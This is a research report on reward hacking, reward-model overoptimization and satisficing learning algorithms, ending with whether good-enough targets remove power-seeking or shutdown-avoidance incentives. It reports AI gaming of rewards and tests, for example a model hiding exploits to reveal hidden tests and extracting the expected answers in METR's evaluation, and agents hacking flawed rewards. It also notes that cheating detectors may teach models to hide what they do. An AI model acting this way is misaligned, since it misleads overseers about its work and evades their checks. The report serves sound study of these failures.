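Developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is the measured reward, and what people actually prefer is closer to the true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the true value changes as training raises the measured reward. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels.

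They then applied optimization pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest measured reward wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. Either way, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. Their distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Two formulas fitted the results:

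True value with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

True value with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both curves rise to a peak, then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n formula implies that moderate overshooting does little harm. If the true value peaks at n = 100, choosing from 1,000 answers would lose only about 8% of the improvement, and losing all of it would take about five million answers. Reinforcement learning is riskier because nothing in the method limits how far the model can move. Larger reward models and more training data both slowed the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

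These results fit the assumption that hacks take more effort to find. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep favoring length after extra length stops helping. The language model starts far from such answers, so stopping early avoids them. But Gao and colleagues caution that their language models weren't powerful enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and that the formulas may break down for models that are.

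### Sudden changes in behavior

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the setting. In some settings they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations.

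For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars a little. Agents with large networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway moving but left the passengers stuck.

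The small networks behaved well because they hadn't found the reward hack, not because they had a moderate goal. A good-enough goal doesn't stop a large network from finding the hack, but it might remove the reason to use it if the threshold is an average speed that the agent can reach while merging. However, testing gradually larger networks might not show designers that they need such a threshold.

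The other four flawed rewards did no harm when the networks grew. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, though some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level while the simulation kept running. In these tests, more capability made hacking more likely, but whether the hacking did any damage depended on the flaw in the reward.

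Gao and colleagues got a different result with language models. Performance peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. But the researchers compared only two sizes, and their reward model's errors were gradual, whereas stopping a car on a ramp is a distinct strategy that an agent either finds or doesn't.

### Deciding when to stop

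Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a rule guaranteed to stop the agent before the true reward falls. They first measured how often it falls. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of true and measured rewards, and trained agents with increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell. This share depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't measure how common such falls are in real tasks.

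Their explanation is geometric. They describe an agent's behavior by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes every possible strategy a point in a many-sided solid. Training moves the agent through the solid in the direction that raises the measured reward fastest. If the measured reward roughly agrees with the true one, both rise at first. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along the face. The new direction still raises the measured reward but may lower the true one.

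Each turn also makes the remaining gains smaller, and the stopping rule uses this:

Stop when (gain in measured reward)/(change in behavior) < sin θ × (greatest possible gain per unit of change)

The angle θ is an upper limit on the disagreement between the two rewards. At 0°, they rank all strategies identically. If the designer sets this limit at 30°, training stops once each unit of change brings less than half of the greatest possible gain. At 10°, training continues until each unit brings less than 17% of that gain.

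The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even though most would still be rising. If the real disagreement exceeds θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the agent does as much damage as one that never stops.

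A threshold S stops optimization at a set level of reward, whereas this rule stops it when further gains require too much change in policy. A designer using the rule needs to know how inaccurate the reward is, but not what honest behavior can achieve. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the inaccuracy from expert judgments of the true reward, which may not be available.

### Rewards with a ceiling

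*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports that the true value, measured as agreement with human preferences, typically improves only early in a language model's training and often deteriorates later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists ways to limit reward hacking, including a budget for how far training may move the model, early stopping, and bounds on the reward.

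Capping the reward comes closest to setting a good-enough goal. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, and replaced each measured reward r with min(r, 5.0). Up to a constant, this is the negative of the shortfall below a threshold of 5. Satisficing regret adds up the same kind of shortfall, but for an average reward instead of the reward for each answer. The cap reduced reward hacking, and so did a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the stronger penalty, the measured reward fell while the share of answers that a judge preferred to the starting model's rose. The judge was another language model, DeepSeek-V3, so "true value" here means that model's opinion.

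They also compared several ways of reshaping the reward. Their own method subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. An answer 2 points better than the reference earns 0.88 and one 4 points better earns 0.98, so further improvement adds almost no reward. The table shows some of the methods' win rates against the starting model on a standard benchmark, after one pass through the training data. The win rates are corrected for answer length.

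| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50% | 899 |
| Measured reward, unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 71% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward's ceiling moves with the running mean, so it rises as the model's scores improve, much like one of Simon's aspiration levels, and the model always has something to gain. That is probably only part of why clipping failed, because the rescaled reward also has a moving ceiling and did well. Rescaling makes a given improvement count for less as the range of observed rewards widens, which may explain the difference.

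The ceiling may help by keeping training stable rather than by restraining the model. The training algorithm relies on a second network that predicts future rewards, and very large rewards make this network unstable. The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that doesn't use such a network, which Fu and colleagues take as support for this explanation. They also found that the sigmoid makes it less critical exactly when training stops. The training reward reaches a plateau while the win rate is still high, so developers can stop at the plateau without measuring the true value.

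A fixed ceiling and a penalty for moving away from the starting model work well together. If training maximizes the average reward minus η times the KL divergence, and runs until no further improvement is possible, then

Chance of an answer ∝ (its chance under the starting model) × exp(reward/η)

Suppose an honest answer scores 5 and a faulty one scores 6, with η at 0.1, one of the values Fu and colleagues tested. Without a ceiling, training multiplies the odds of the faulty answer against the honest one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a ceiling of 5, those odds stay the same as in the starting model. The trained model then chooses among acceptable answers as the random searcher chooses among acceptable pages, and the quantilizer's bound applies. Real training stops well short of the optimum the formula describes, so the formula shows only the direction of a ceiling's effect.

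### Shortcuts the model already knows

This protection depends on the starting model seldom producing faulty answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested that by placing language models in simple grid worlds, where they saw one reward while the researchers also scored them on a hidden safety objective. Without any training on the task, leading models got high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden objective. Training smaller models, of up to 14 billion parameters, produced the same pattern, and changing the prompts and training method didn't remove it.

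These models had already been trained extensively, so the result shows only that a learner may need no further optimization to hack a new task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) raises the same issue for programming tasks, where earlier studies had left open whether hacking comes purely from reinforcement learning or is already latent in the model when that training begins.

Reinforcement learning can also introduce new hacks. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after training with three algorithms on exploitable rewards, and found that training created failures the earlier models didn't have. A separate check found that hacking was more common among answers that scored higher after training than among answers overall.

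The two findings are compatible, since a model can start with some tendency to hack, and further training can strengthen it or add new tricks. Together they make it hard to choose a safe amount of training in advance. *SimHack* (2026) addresses this problem by predicting, before training starts, when detectable hacking will begin. It finds that the model's initial tendency to hack isn't enough for this prediction, because the whole training recipe matters. Changing the order and choice of training tasks delayed hacking and improved honest performance. Similarly, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier work for taking the reward model as given, and studies how far training can move from the starting model with the available preference data.

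The assumption behind stopping early holds best when the reward's errors grow gradually as the model moves away from familiar answers. It fails when the model would try the shortcut anyway.

### Pass or fail

Developers often train and test programming agents with a reward of 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. This caps the reward at 1, but models still cheat to reach it.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden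 tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The measured time horizon depends mostly on how one scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

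METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. On several of the long tasks, every attempt METR had collected involved cheating, so excluding those attempts left no data.

A ceiling on reward removes the gain from doing better than passing, so it would discourage a model from writing absurdly long answers to get a higher score from a reward model. It wouldn't discourage a programming agent from cheating on tests, because cheating makes a pass more likely. If honest work passes the tests 40% of the time and a shortcut passes 95% of the time, training on pass or fail will favor the shortcut. The ceiling limits the reward for each task, but training still maximizes the share of tasks passed.

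Suppose that, instead of maximizing, the agent simply samples attempts until one passes, and that 2% of its attempts are successful cheats whatever the task:

| Task | Attempts that pass honestly | Attempts that pass by cheating | Chance that the first pass is a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Harder | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Very hard | 1% | 2% | 67% |

The agent is a satisficer in Simon's sense, and its tendency to cheat never changes. Its results get worse because honest solutions become rare. A pass mark is most dangerous on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, which are the tasks developers most want to use for training and testing.

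If the designers knew what honest work could achieve, they could set a threshold on the average, such as passing 40% of tasks, so that cheating would earn no more than honest work. The alternative is to detect cheating and score it no higher than honest failure, as METR did. But *SimHack* points out that putting a cheating detector into the training reward may teach models to hide what they do.

### Keeping a quantity within a range

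The experiments so far concern flawed rewards. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models stick to a moderate goal when the reward is correct. They used two small models that were old by 2026, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps. In one task, the model chose how much to add to a quantity at each step to keep it close to a target, while random changes pushed it up or down. Each unit added earned 1 point, but if the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. The model saw its rewards and the whole history.

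Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often succeeded for a while and then let one of them keep growing. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units of the second quantity at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it was still raising the amount at step 99, when it added 325. By then the quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. That step earned 325 points for the addition and lost about 110,000 for the distance from the target.

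In another task, the models divided ten units between two totals at each step. Each total had diminishing returns, so keeping them balanced earned more reward, but both models tended to put everything into one. After the first ten steps of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total every step, and finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. An explicit hint about balance helped but did not eliminate the failures.

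Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe this as resembling a runaway optimizer, but the models weren't hacking the reward, because their behavior lowered their scores. The additions rose by five at nearly every turn, which looks more like continuing a number pattern than pursuing a maximum. The possible explanations that Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose include that models copy their own recent actions, that they fall back on maximizing when uncertain, and that training with simple sums of rewards favors extremes. They didn't test these explanations. In a fourth task, about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini took too little, which doesn't fit a general drift toward maximizing.

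The study reports no overall failure rates, and its published examples were selected to show the failures, so we can't tell from it how often they happen or whether current models fail in the same way. It does show that stating a bounded goal and supplying a bounded reward isn't enough to get bounded behavior. Satisficing bandit algorithms don't have this weakness because the threshold is part of the program, which applies it the same way at every step.

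### What a general limit would cost

Google DeepMind doesn't expect satisficers and quantilizers to be worth the loss in performance. Shah and colleagues argue that optimizing less would significantly reduce an agent's performance because it restricts planning and execution uniformly. This restriction applies to every task, including the many where the reward is accurate and more optimization would improve the work.

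Karwowski and colleagues' results support this concern, since their rule that prevented every drop in true reward also gave up a good deal of potential true reward. Fu and colleagues' results point the other way, because limiting the reward led to much better answers. The difference depends on the comparison: a limited system looks better than one that has badly overoptimized but worse than one that stopped at the ideal moment. Also, DeepMind's concern is about limits on what an agent does when it is used, whereas these experiments limit its training.

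*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) takes the opposite position without replying to DeepMind directly. It argues that approximation and other errors prevent general-purpose AI systems from satisfying their objectives perfectly, and that strong optimization can reduce the developers' true value without bound. It therefore calls for a principled limit on optimization. If the possible loss is unbounded, giving up significant ordinary performance may be justified. DeepMind's plan is also meant to prevent severe harm, so the disagreement is partly about whether other methods can prevent it with less loss of performance.

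Shah and colleagues prefer to limit the kind of optimization. In one approach, training rewards an agent for each step according to whether a trusted overseer approves of it, and ignores later results. A programming agent that writes its own tests then gains nothing from writing tests that are easy to cheat. They cite experiments in which this approach prevented hacks that take several steps. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that the true reward dropped less when they trained short-sighted agents. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most designs for limiting optimization are untested in frontier systems. Their judgment about how much is lost by using satisficers is therefore an expectation, and their paper doesn't show how large the loss would be.

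A higher threshold would reduce this drawback, but it may leave only the hacks above the threshold, as on the help pages. Varying the threshold by task could avoid some of this. *SimHack* identifies the training tasks that contribute most to hacking, which is a possible way to decide where the threshold should change.

Experiments on the bandit algorithms don't settle how thresholds affect reward hacking. The papers that introduced SAT-UCB, SELECT and satisficing Thompson sampling measured regret and assumed that the rewards were correct. The closest experiment is the one by Everitt and colleagues with a corrupt tile, but their agent visits every state before choosing at random, which none of the three algorithms does. A direct test would be easy to run. It would need a set of arms with known true values, at least one faulty arm whose observed reward is above the threshold, and a count of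 how often each algorithm settles on that arm.

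## Do bandit results carry over to agents that act over many steps?

In a bandit problem, a choice affects only the immediate reward. Showing page D to one visitor doesn't change what the learner can show the next. In most other tasks, an action also changes what the agent can do afterwards. For example, when the boat in the racing game steered into the lagoon, three targets came within reach. Researchers have extended the constant bound on satisficing regret to such tasks, but their algorithm still looks for the best strategy. Agents that aim to hit a set total do not maximize, but the proof that they succeed assumes they know in advance what each action can lead to.

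### When a good choice earns nothing

Researchers usually model a task with many steps as a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. As Michel notes, a bandit is the special case with a single state, so every arm leads back to it.

Suppose the company has only one help page. While its instructions are up to date, 88% of visitors press the button. After three days the instructions go out of date, and the share falls to 50%. An update takes a day, during which nobody can see the page, and then the instructions stay up to date for another three days. The threshold is 0.60.

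| Strategy | Long-run average reward | Average shortfall if each day counts separately |
|---|---|---|
| Update every fourth day | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Never update | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Updating the page regularly meets the threshold, while never updating it does not. But the update day earns nothing and falls 0.60 short, so a learner that minimizes the sum of its daily shortfalls would leave the page out of date. Michel points out that in some tasks every acceptable strategy includes actions that look unacceptable on their own. He therefore applies the threshold S to a strategy's long-run average, so its shortfall is max(S − its average, 0).

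A learner could treat every strategy as an arm, but the bandit bounds grow with the number of arms, and there are too many strategies. With ten states and five actions in each, there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. But strategies overlap, so when the learner tries an action in a state, it learns something about every strategy that takes that action there. Michel used this overlap to prove a limit on how many steps a learner spends on unacceptable strategies, for tasks in which an action always leads to the same next state.

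### A constant bound for whole strategies

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner proved a similar result for tasks in which chance affects the next state. Their algorithm, SAT-RL, works as follows, where N is the number of states:

1. Try every action in every state at least N + 1 times, and build an estimated model of the task from the results.
2. Work out the best strategy in the estimated model.
3. If that strategy's estimated average is at least S, follow it until it has visited every state that it keeps returning to. Then go back to step 2.
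4. Otherwise, try every action in every state N more times, and go back to step 2.

If the best strategy's true average is above S, the expected satisficing regret of SAT-RL stays below a constant however long it runs. As in a bandit, exceeding S adds no regret.

The constant is much larger than in a bandit. By Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's analysis, the estimated model is accurate enough to show that the best strategy is acceptable once the learner has tried every action in every state about this many times:

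Samples = (4N(m + 1)²/G²) × ln(8N(m + 1)²/G²)

Here G is again the amount by which the best average exceeds S, and m is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, if the agent takes the quickest route. With ten states, an m of five and a G of 0.10, the formula gives 1.8 million samples of each action in each state, or 90 million in all if there are five actions. For comparison, the margin that Feng and colleagues use to certify a single arm shrinks to 0.10 after about 3,200 plays. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner think that several factors in their bound are artifacts of the proof, so the number actually needed is probably smaller. The learner needs more samples than in a bandit because it has to estimate where actions lead as well as their rewards, and small errors add up as it follows a strategy.

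The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption ensures that the agent can always recover from a mistake. It is harmless for a robot learning to move around a room, but it excludes irreversible accidents, which are among those safety researchers most want to prevent.

Even where every mistake is reversible, SAT-RL makes many of them by design. Suppose that one action sends a misleading email to every customer, and the agent can take it in any of ten states. SAT-RL would send the email at least 110 times before it compared any strategy with the threshold. Michel observed that, at least in the worst case that regret bounds consider, a satisficing learner still has to explore every option, and the saving comes from exploring them for only a limited time.

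In step 2, SAT-RL maximizes. Ortner writes in *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, a proposal for follow-up research, that the planning routines "simply use optimization" and that the algorithm executes the best strategy of the estimated model. He suggests that in large tasks a learner could find an acceptable strategy much faster than the best one, for instance with weighted A*, a search method that accepts a somewhat worse route to reduce computation. But he leaves open how to weigh computation against regret, and he expects the regret guarantees to be weaker. The likely reason, as with SELECT, is that a higher estimate leaves more room for error.

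In the boat race, circling the lagoon outscored human players. If S were the average human score, SAT-RL could choose a proper race, but it would usually circle, because circling is the best strategy in an accurate model. A designer who checked the actions one at a time might also find nothing wrong, because hitting a target is part of the game and only the endless repetition is a fault.

Two other bandit results also carry over. If S lies between the averages of the best and second-best strategies, SAT-RL also has constant ordinary regret, so aiming for a good-enough average is again a way to find the best strategy. If no strategy reaches S, a second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, does about as well as UCRL2, the standard maximizing algorithm for tasks of many steps that SAT-UCRL uses to explore.

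Hajiabolhassan and Ortner also prove nothing about finding the best strategy when several are acceptable. They note that an algorithm can't in general have constant satisficing regret and also be sure of approaching the best strategy, because that would require it to keep trying options below S. SAT-RL may therefore settle for less than the best strategy, but only when its samples make that strategy look worse than it is.

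### A fixed mix of the best and the worst

*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* describes agents that Clément Dumas developed during a two-month internship with Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. These agents aim for a total reward that equals a target on average over many runs. Because an average above the target counts as a miss, the best strategy is useful to them only if the target is that high.

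Dumas and Heitzig started from Q-learning. For each action in each state, the learner keeps an estimate of the total reward it will collect from then on if it takes that action. These estimates are called action values. The learner picks the action with the highest value, sees the reward and the next state, and corrects its estimate. The first version of their agent replaces "the highest value" with a fixed mix:

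Value to aim for = (1 − λ) × lowest action value + λ × highest action value

The parameter λ, which Dumas and Heitzig call the local relative aspiration, sets the agent's target between the lowest action value (λ = 0) and the highest (λ = 1). If no action has exactly the target value, the agent chooses at random between an action above it and an action below it, with probabilities that make the expected value equal the target. Another intern proved that the learned values converge for every λ.

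A fixed mix can force the agent to gamble when a sure plan exists. Suppose an agent buys paper for an office that needs two boxes, and it can order either two boxes or none on each of Monday and Tuesday. It can guarantee two boxes by ordering on Monday and not on Tuesday, which means λ = 1 on the first day and λ = 0 on the second. If λ must be the same on both days, the expected total is 4λ, so only λ = 0.5 gives an average of two boxes. The agent then tosses a coin each day, and it buys two boxes half the time, none a quarter of the time and four a quarter of the time.

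The fixed mix has another drawback, which is that a designer can't tell from λ how much reward the agent will collect. In a bandit the relationship is a straight line, because each choice earns its own reward and nothing else. In a task of many steps it depends on how the steps connect, as two small examples show for λ = 0.5:

- A prize worth 1 lies behind five doors, and the agent can give up at each door. It goes through each door half the time, so it collects 0.03 on average.
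- Someone offers the agent a prize worth 1 up to five times, and the task ends when the agent accepts. It accepts half the time at each offer, so it collects 0.97 on average.

The same moderate-looking setting of λ produces an agent that achieves almost nothing in one task and nearly the maximum in the other. Dumas and Heitzig say that a λ below 1 guarantees only that the agent will not maximize. It may still come close enough to maximizing that it tries to exploit the reward.

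Their experiments agree with this. They used DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the action values, and scaled the rewards so that the maximum total was 1. In a bandit with several rounds, the total rose linearly with λ. In a small grid version of the boat race, it seemed to rise quadratically, as it would with two doors in a row, where the agent collects λ². In a third task, an empty room with an exit, the curve also looked quadratic but was noisy and had a drop. They attributed the drop to the instability of DQN in that room, which they had no time to tune. They measured only reward, so the experiments don't show whether a boat with a moderate λ raced properly or circled a little less.

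### Passing a target from step to step

Since λ is unpredictable, Dumas and Heitzig also tried giving the agent the total reward as its target. The agent then needs a rule for what to aim for after the first step. An obvious rule is to subtract the reward received so far, so an agent with a target of 10 and a first reward of 3 aims for 7 over the remaining steps. They call this the hard update, and it fails when luck makes the remaining target impossible to reach.

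Suppose the target is 10, and the agent takes an action with two equally likely results. Either it earns 15 at once and the task ends, or it earns nothing and can then collect any amount from 0 to 10. In the first case, the remaining target is −5, which the agent can't reach, so the total is 15. In the second case, the agent collects the full 10. The average total is 12.5, which is above the target.

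Aspiration rescaling avoids this by looking at the range of totals that an action can lead to:

Position = (target − lowest expected total)/(highest expected total − lowest expected total)

The agent then aims for the same relative position within the range of expected totals available from whatever state it reaches. In the example, the action's expected total ranges from 7.5 (the average of 15 and 0) to 12.5 (the average of 15 and 10), and the target of 10 is halfway between them. If the agent is unlucky, it aims halfway between 0 and 10 and collects 5. The average is then (15 + 5)/2 = 10, which matches the target.

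The subtraction rule gives totals of 15 or 10, while rescaling gives 15 or 5, so rescaling brings no run closer to the target and leaves half of them further away. This happens because the goal concerns the average over many runs. Such a goal suits an agent that buys paper every week, since surpluses and shortages even out, but it is much less suitable for a task that the agent carries out once.

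Rescaling has the better guarantee, but the subtraction rule gave more stable results in the experiments. Dumas and Heitzig built a version that could be set anywhere between the two rules, and it worked well only when close to subtraction. In the repeated bandit, they could see that the problem started with the network's estimates, which were too low early in training. So whatever the target, the agent began each run with the actions that earned the most and overshot the target. Later in training, it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the run.

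They attribute the difference to how accurate the estimates have to be. Suppose three actions have true totals of 2, 5 and 8, and the learner estimates them at half their size, as 1, 2.5 and 4. A maximizer still picks the right action, because only the ranking matters. An agent with a target of 5 has no estimate that high, so it picks the action with the nearest one, which is the action worth 8. It will keep maximizing by mistake until its estimates improve.

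The subtraction rule tolerates such errors better, because the agent sees the rewards it has received and can sometimes stop collecting once it has enough. Rescaling needs accurate estimates of an action's value and of its lowest and highest totals. In the first version, the agent also learned all three along with its behavior, so an error in one affected the others.

Dumas and Heitzig tested this explanation by training two fixed-mix agents separately and using their estimates as the ends of the range. After 100,000 steps in the repeated bandit and the boat race, both agents had settled into their final behavior, but their estimates were still too low, and rescaling did worse than subtraction. After a million steps, the estimates had improved and rescaling matched subtraction, while subtraction's results hadn't changed. In the empty room, the method still did poorly. One agent had mostly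 learned to linger in a corner while the other headed for the exit. Dumas and Heitzig suspect that neither had seen enough of the part of the room where the other spent its time, but they didn't check this.

This evidence comes from a short project on three simple tasks, but the explanation should apply more widely. To check whether an arm's average is above 0.60, a learner needs an accurate estimate only if that average is close to 0.60, so it can be very wrong about E without increasing its satisficing regret. To hit an average of 0.60 by mixing arms, it needs accurate estimates of the averages of those arms. In a bandit, it can get these by playing each arm repeatedly and averaging the rewards. In a task of many steps, an action's value also depends on what the agent will do later, which may still be changing as it learns.

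### Target sets for an agent that knows the task

Heitzig continued the work in a project called SatisfIA and turned from learning to planning. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, assume that the agent already has a correct model of the task, including the odds of every next state. They also assume that the task is finite and that the agent never returns to a state it has left. (Counting the time as part of the state ensures this in any task with a deadline.)

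Their agent can track several quantities at once, and higher values need not be better. The designer specifies which combinations of expected totals are acceptable. One of their examples is an agent that should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The acceptable combinations must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

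The agent works out which combinations of expected totals it can still reach from each state and after each action. It then carries the target set forward in two alternating moves:

1. In a state, it gives each candidate action a target set that the action can fulfill, and picks among the candidates with odds that keep the average inside the state's target set.
2. After an action, it gives the state that it has reached a target set that this state can fulfill, chosen so that the average over all possible next states stays inside the action's target set.

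Both moves are always possible if the target set contains at least one reachable combination at the start. So the agent meets the target exactly, in expectation, whatever chance events occur along the way. In a bandit, a learner can't know beforehand whether its threshold is reachable, but an agent with a correct model can calculate whether it is.

For a single quantity, the sets are just ranges. Suppose the paper-buying agent should end up with 4 to 6 boxes on average. Ordering from supplier X can lead to a total anywhere from 0 to 3, and ordering from supplier Y to a total from 5 to 10. The agent would like to use X, perhaps because X is more reliable. It shifts the target range down until it fits X's range, which gives 1 to 3, and up until it fits Y's, which gives 5 to 7. Then it looks for the highest chance of choosing X that keeps the average between 4 and 6. The answer is a quarter:

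0.25 × (1 to 3) + 0.75 × (5 to 7) = 4 to 6

The agent can also shrink the ranges. If it commits to exactly 3 boxes with X and exactly 5 with Y, it can choose X half the time, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. This gives it more freedom now but less later. Dima and colleagues let the designer control how fast the ranges shrink. They intend the freedom in choosing actions to be used for extra criteria such as safety, which the designer can add without changing the guarantee.

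With several quantities, the reachable combinations form complicated shapes. Dima and colleagues replace each one with a simpler shape whose corners are the expected totals of reference strategies. The number of strategies is one more than the number of quantities, so two quantities give a triangle. They have not proved how long it takes to find suitable strategies, but in simulations with up to eight quantities, the average number of attempts stayed below twice the number of quantities plus one. After that, the computation grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state, so the method is practical for moderate tasks but not for an agent in an open world.

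Designers can also set goals for how likely events should be. For example, an agent might have to deliver a parcel with a probability of at least 95% and damage something with a probability of at most 1%. As with any fixed threshold for success, once the agent meets the first requirement, it has no reason to keep raising its chance of success. The second requirement limits a harm the designers thought of, but not harms the model leaves out.

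Dima and colleagues also consider a designer who asks for at least a certain total, as a satisficer would, with no upper limit. The range at first extends to the highest possible total, but as the agent shrinks it to fit the actions it considers, later ranges may end below the maximum at that point. An agent that begins as a satisficer can thus come to avoid maximizing in more situations, while SAT-RL, given the same kind of goal, looks for the maximum from the beginning.

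The two results therefore suit different agents. SAT-RL starts without knowing where actions lead and learns this by trying everything. The planning agent needs no trials, but its guarantee applies to the totals its model predicts. Dima and colleagues write that reinforcement learning could estimate the reference strategies' totals when no model is available, and report encouraging preliminary results for a single quantity. Learning those totals should be easier than what Dumas and Heitzig first attempted, because the reference strategies don't change with the target. But the guarantee would again depend on accurate values.

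### What carries over

The table lists the bandit results in this report that have a counterpart in tasks of many steps, and those that don't.

| In a bandit | In a task of many steps |
|---|---|
| A limited number of samples is enough to certify an option as acceptable. | This carries over, but the learner must sample actions in many states and travel between them, and the known bounds are far larger. |
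| A reachable threshold keeps satisficing regret constant. | This carries over if the agent can get from any state to any other. A reachable target also makes exact planning possible if the agent has a correct model. |
| A threshold that only the best option meets leads the learner to the best option. | This carries over, with whole strategies as the options. |
| If the threshold is out of reach, SAT-UCB and SELECT maximize. | This carries over to SAT-UCRL. An agent with a correct model can find out beforehand that a target is out of reach. |
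| Overshooting the threshold costs nothing. | This carries over to satisficing regret. It doesn't apply to agents that aim to hit a target. |
| The average reward of a choice shows whether it is acceptable. | This doesn't carry over, because a good strategy may need steps that earn nothing. |
| Some algorithms can stop at the first acceptable option. | SAT-RL can't, because it samples every action in every state and then follows the strategy with the highest estimate. |
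| The learner can drop a bad option at the next play. | This doesn't carry over in general. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner have to assume that the agent can always recover. |
| Mixing arms to hit a target average requires only each arm's own average. | This doesn't carry over, because an action's value depends on later choices. Estimates that are too low can make the agent overshoot. |

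## Does a good-enough target remove the incentive to gain power or avoid shutdown?

A good-enough target doesn't by itself remove the incentive to gain power or avoid shutdown. An agent doesn't need more power to reach an easy target, but the target doesn't stop it from taking some, and a hard target may require more power. Bandit experiments can't settle the question because no arm gives the learner power.

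### Why a bandit learner has no use for power

Showing page D to a visitor doesn't add a sixth page, bring in more visitors or make the learner harder to switch off. A definition of power from a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in detail, makes this exact:

Power of a state = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best achievable total from the state − reward of the state itself)

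The average is over the rewards the agent might have, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well whatever its reward. Every arm of a bandit leads back to the same state, so the choice of arm doesn't change the learner's power.

A SAT-UCB learner that settles on D doesn't gather resources or resist anyone, but neither does UCB1, which is a maximizer. Since the two can't differ in this respect, a bandit learner's behavior here is no evidence about an agent that can gain resources.

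The company could add a sixth option that switches the learner off for good. The problem is then no longer a bandit, because this option removes all the others, and the effect of the threshold depends on how the company counts later visitors. If each of them counts as a visitor who didn't press the button, switching off adds 0.60 of satisficing regret per visitor, more than showing the worst page would. Satisficing regret then gives the learner a reason to stay on, just as ordinary regret does.

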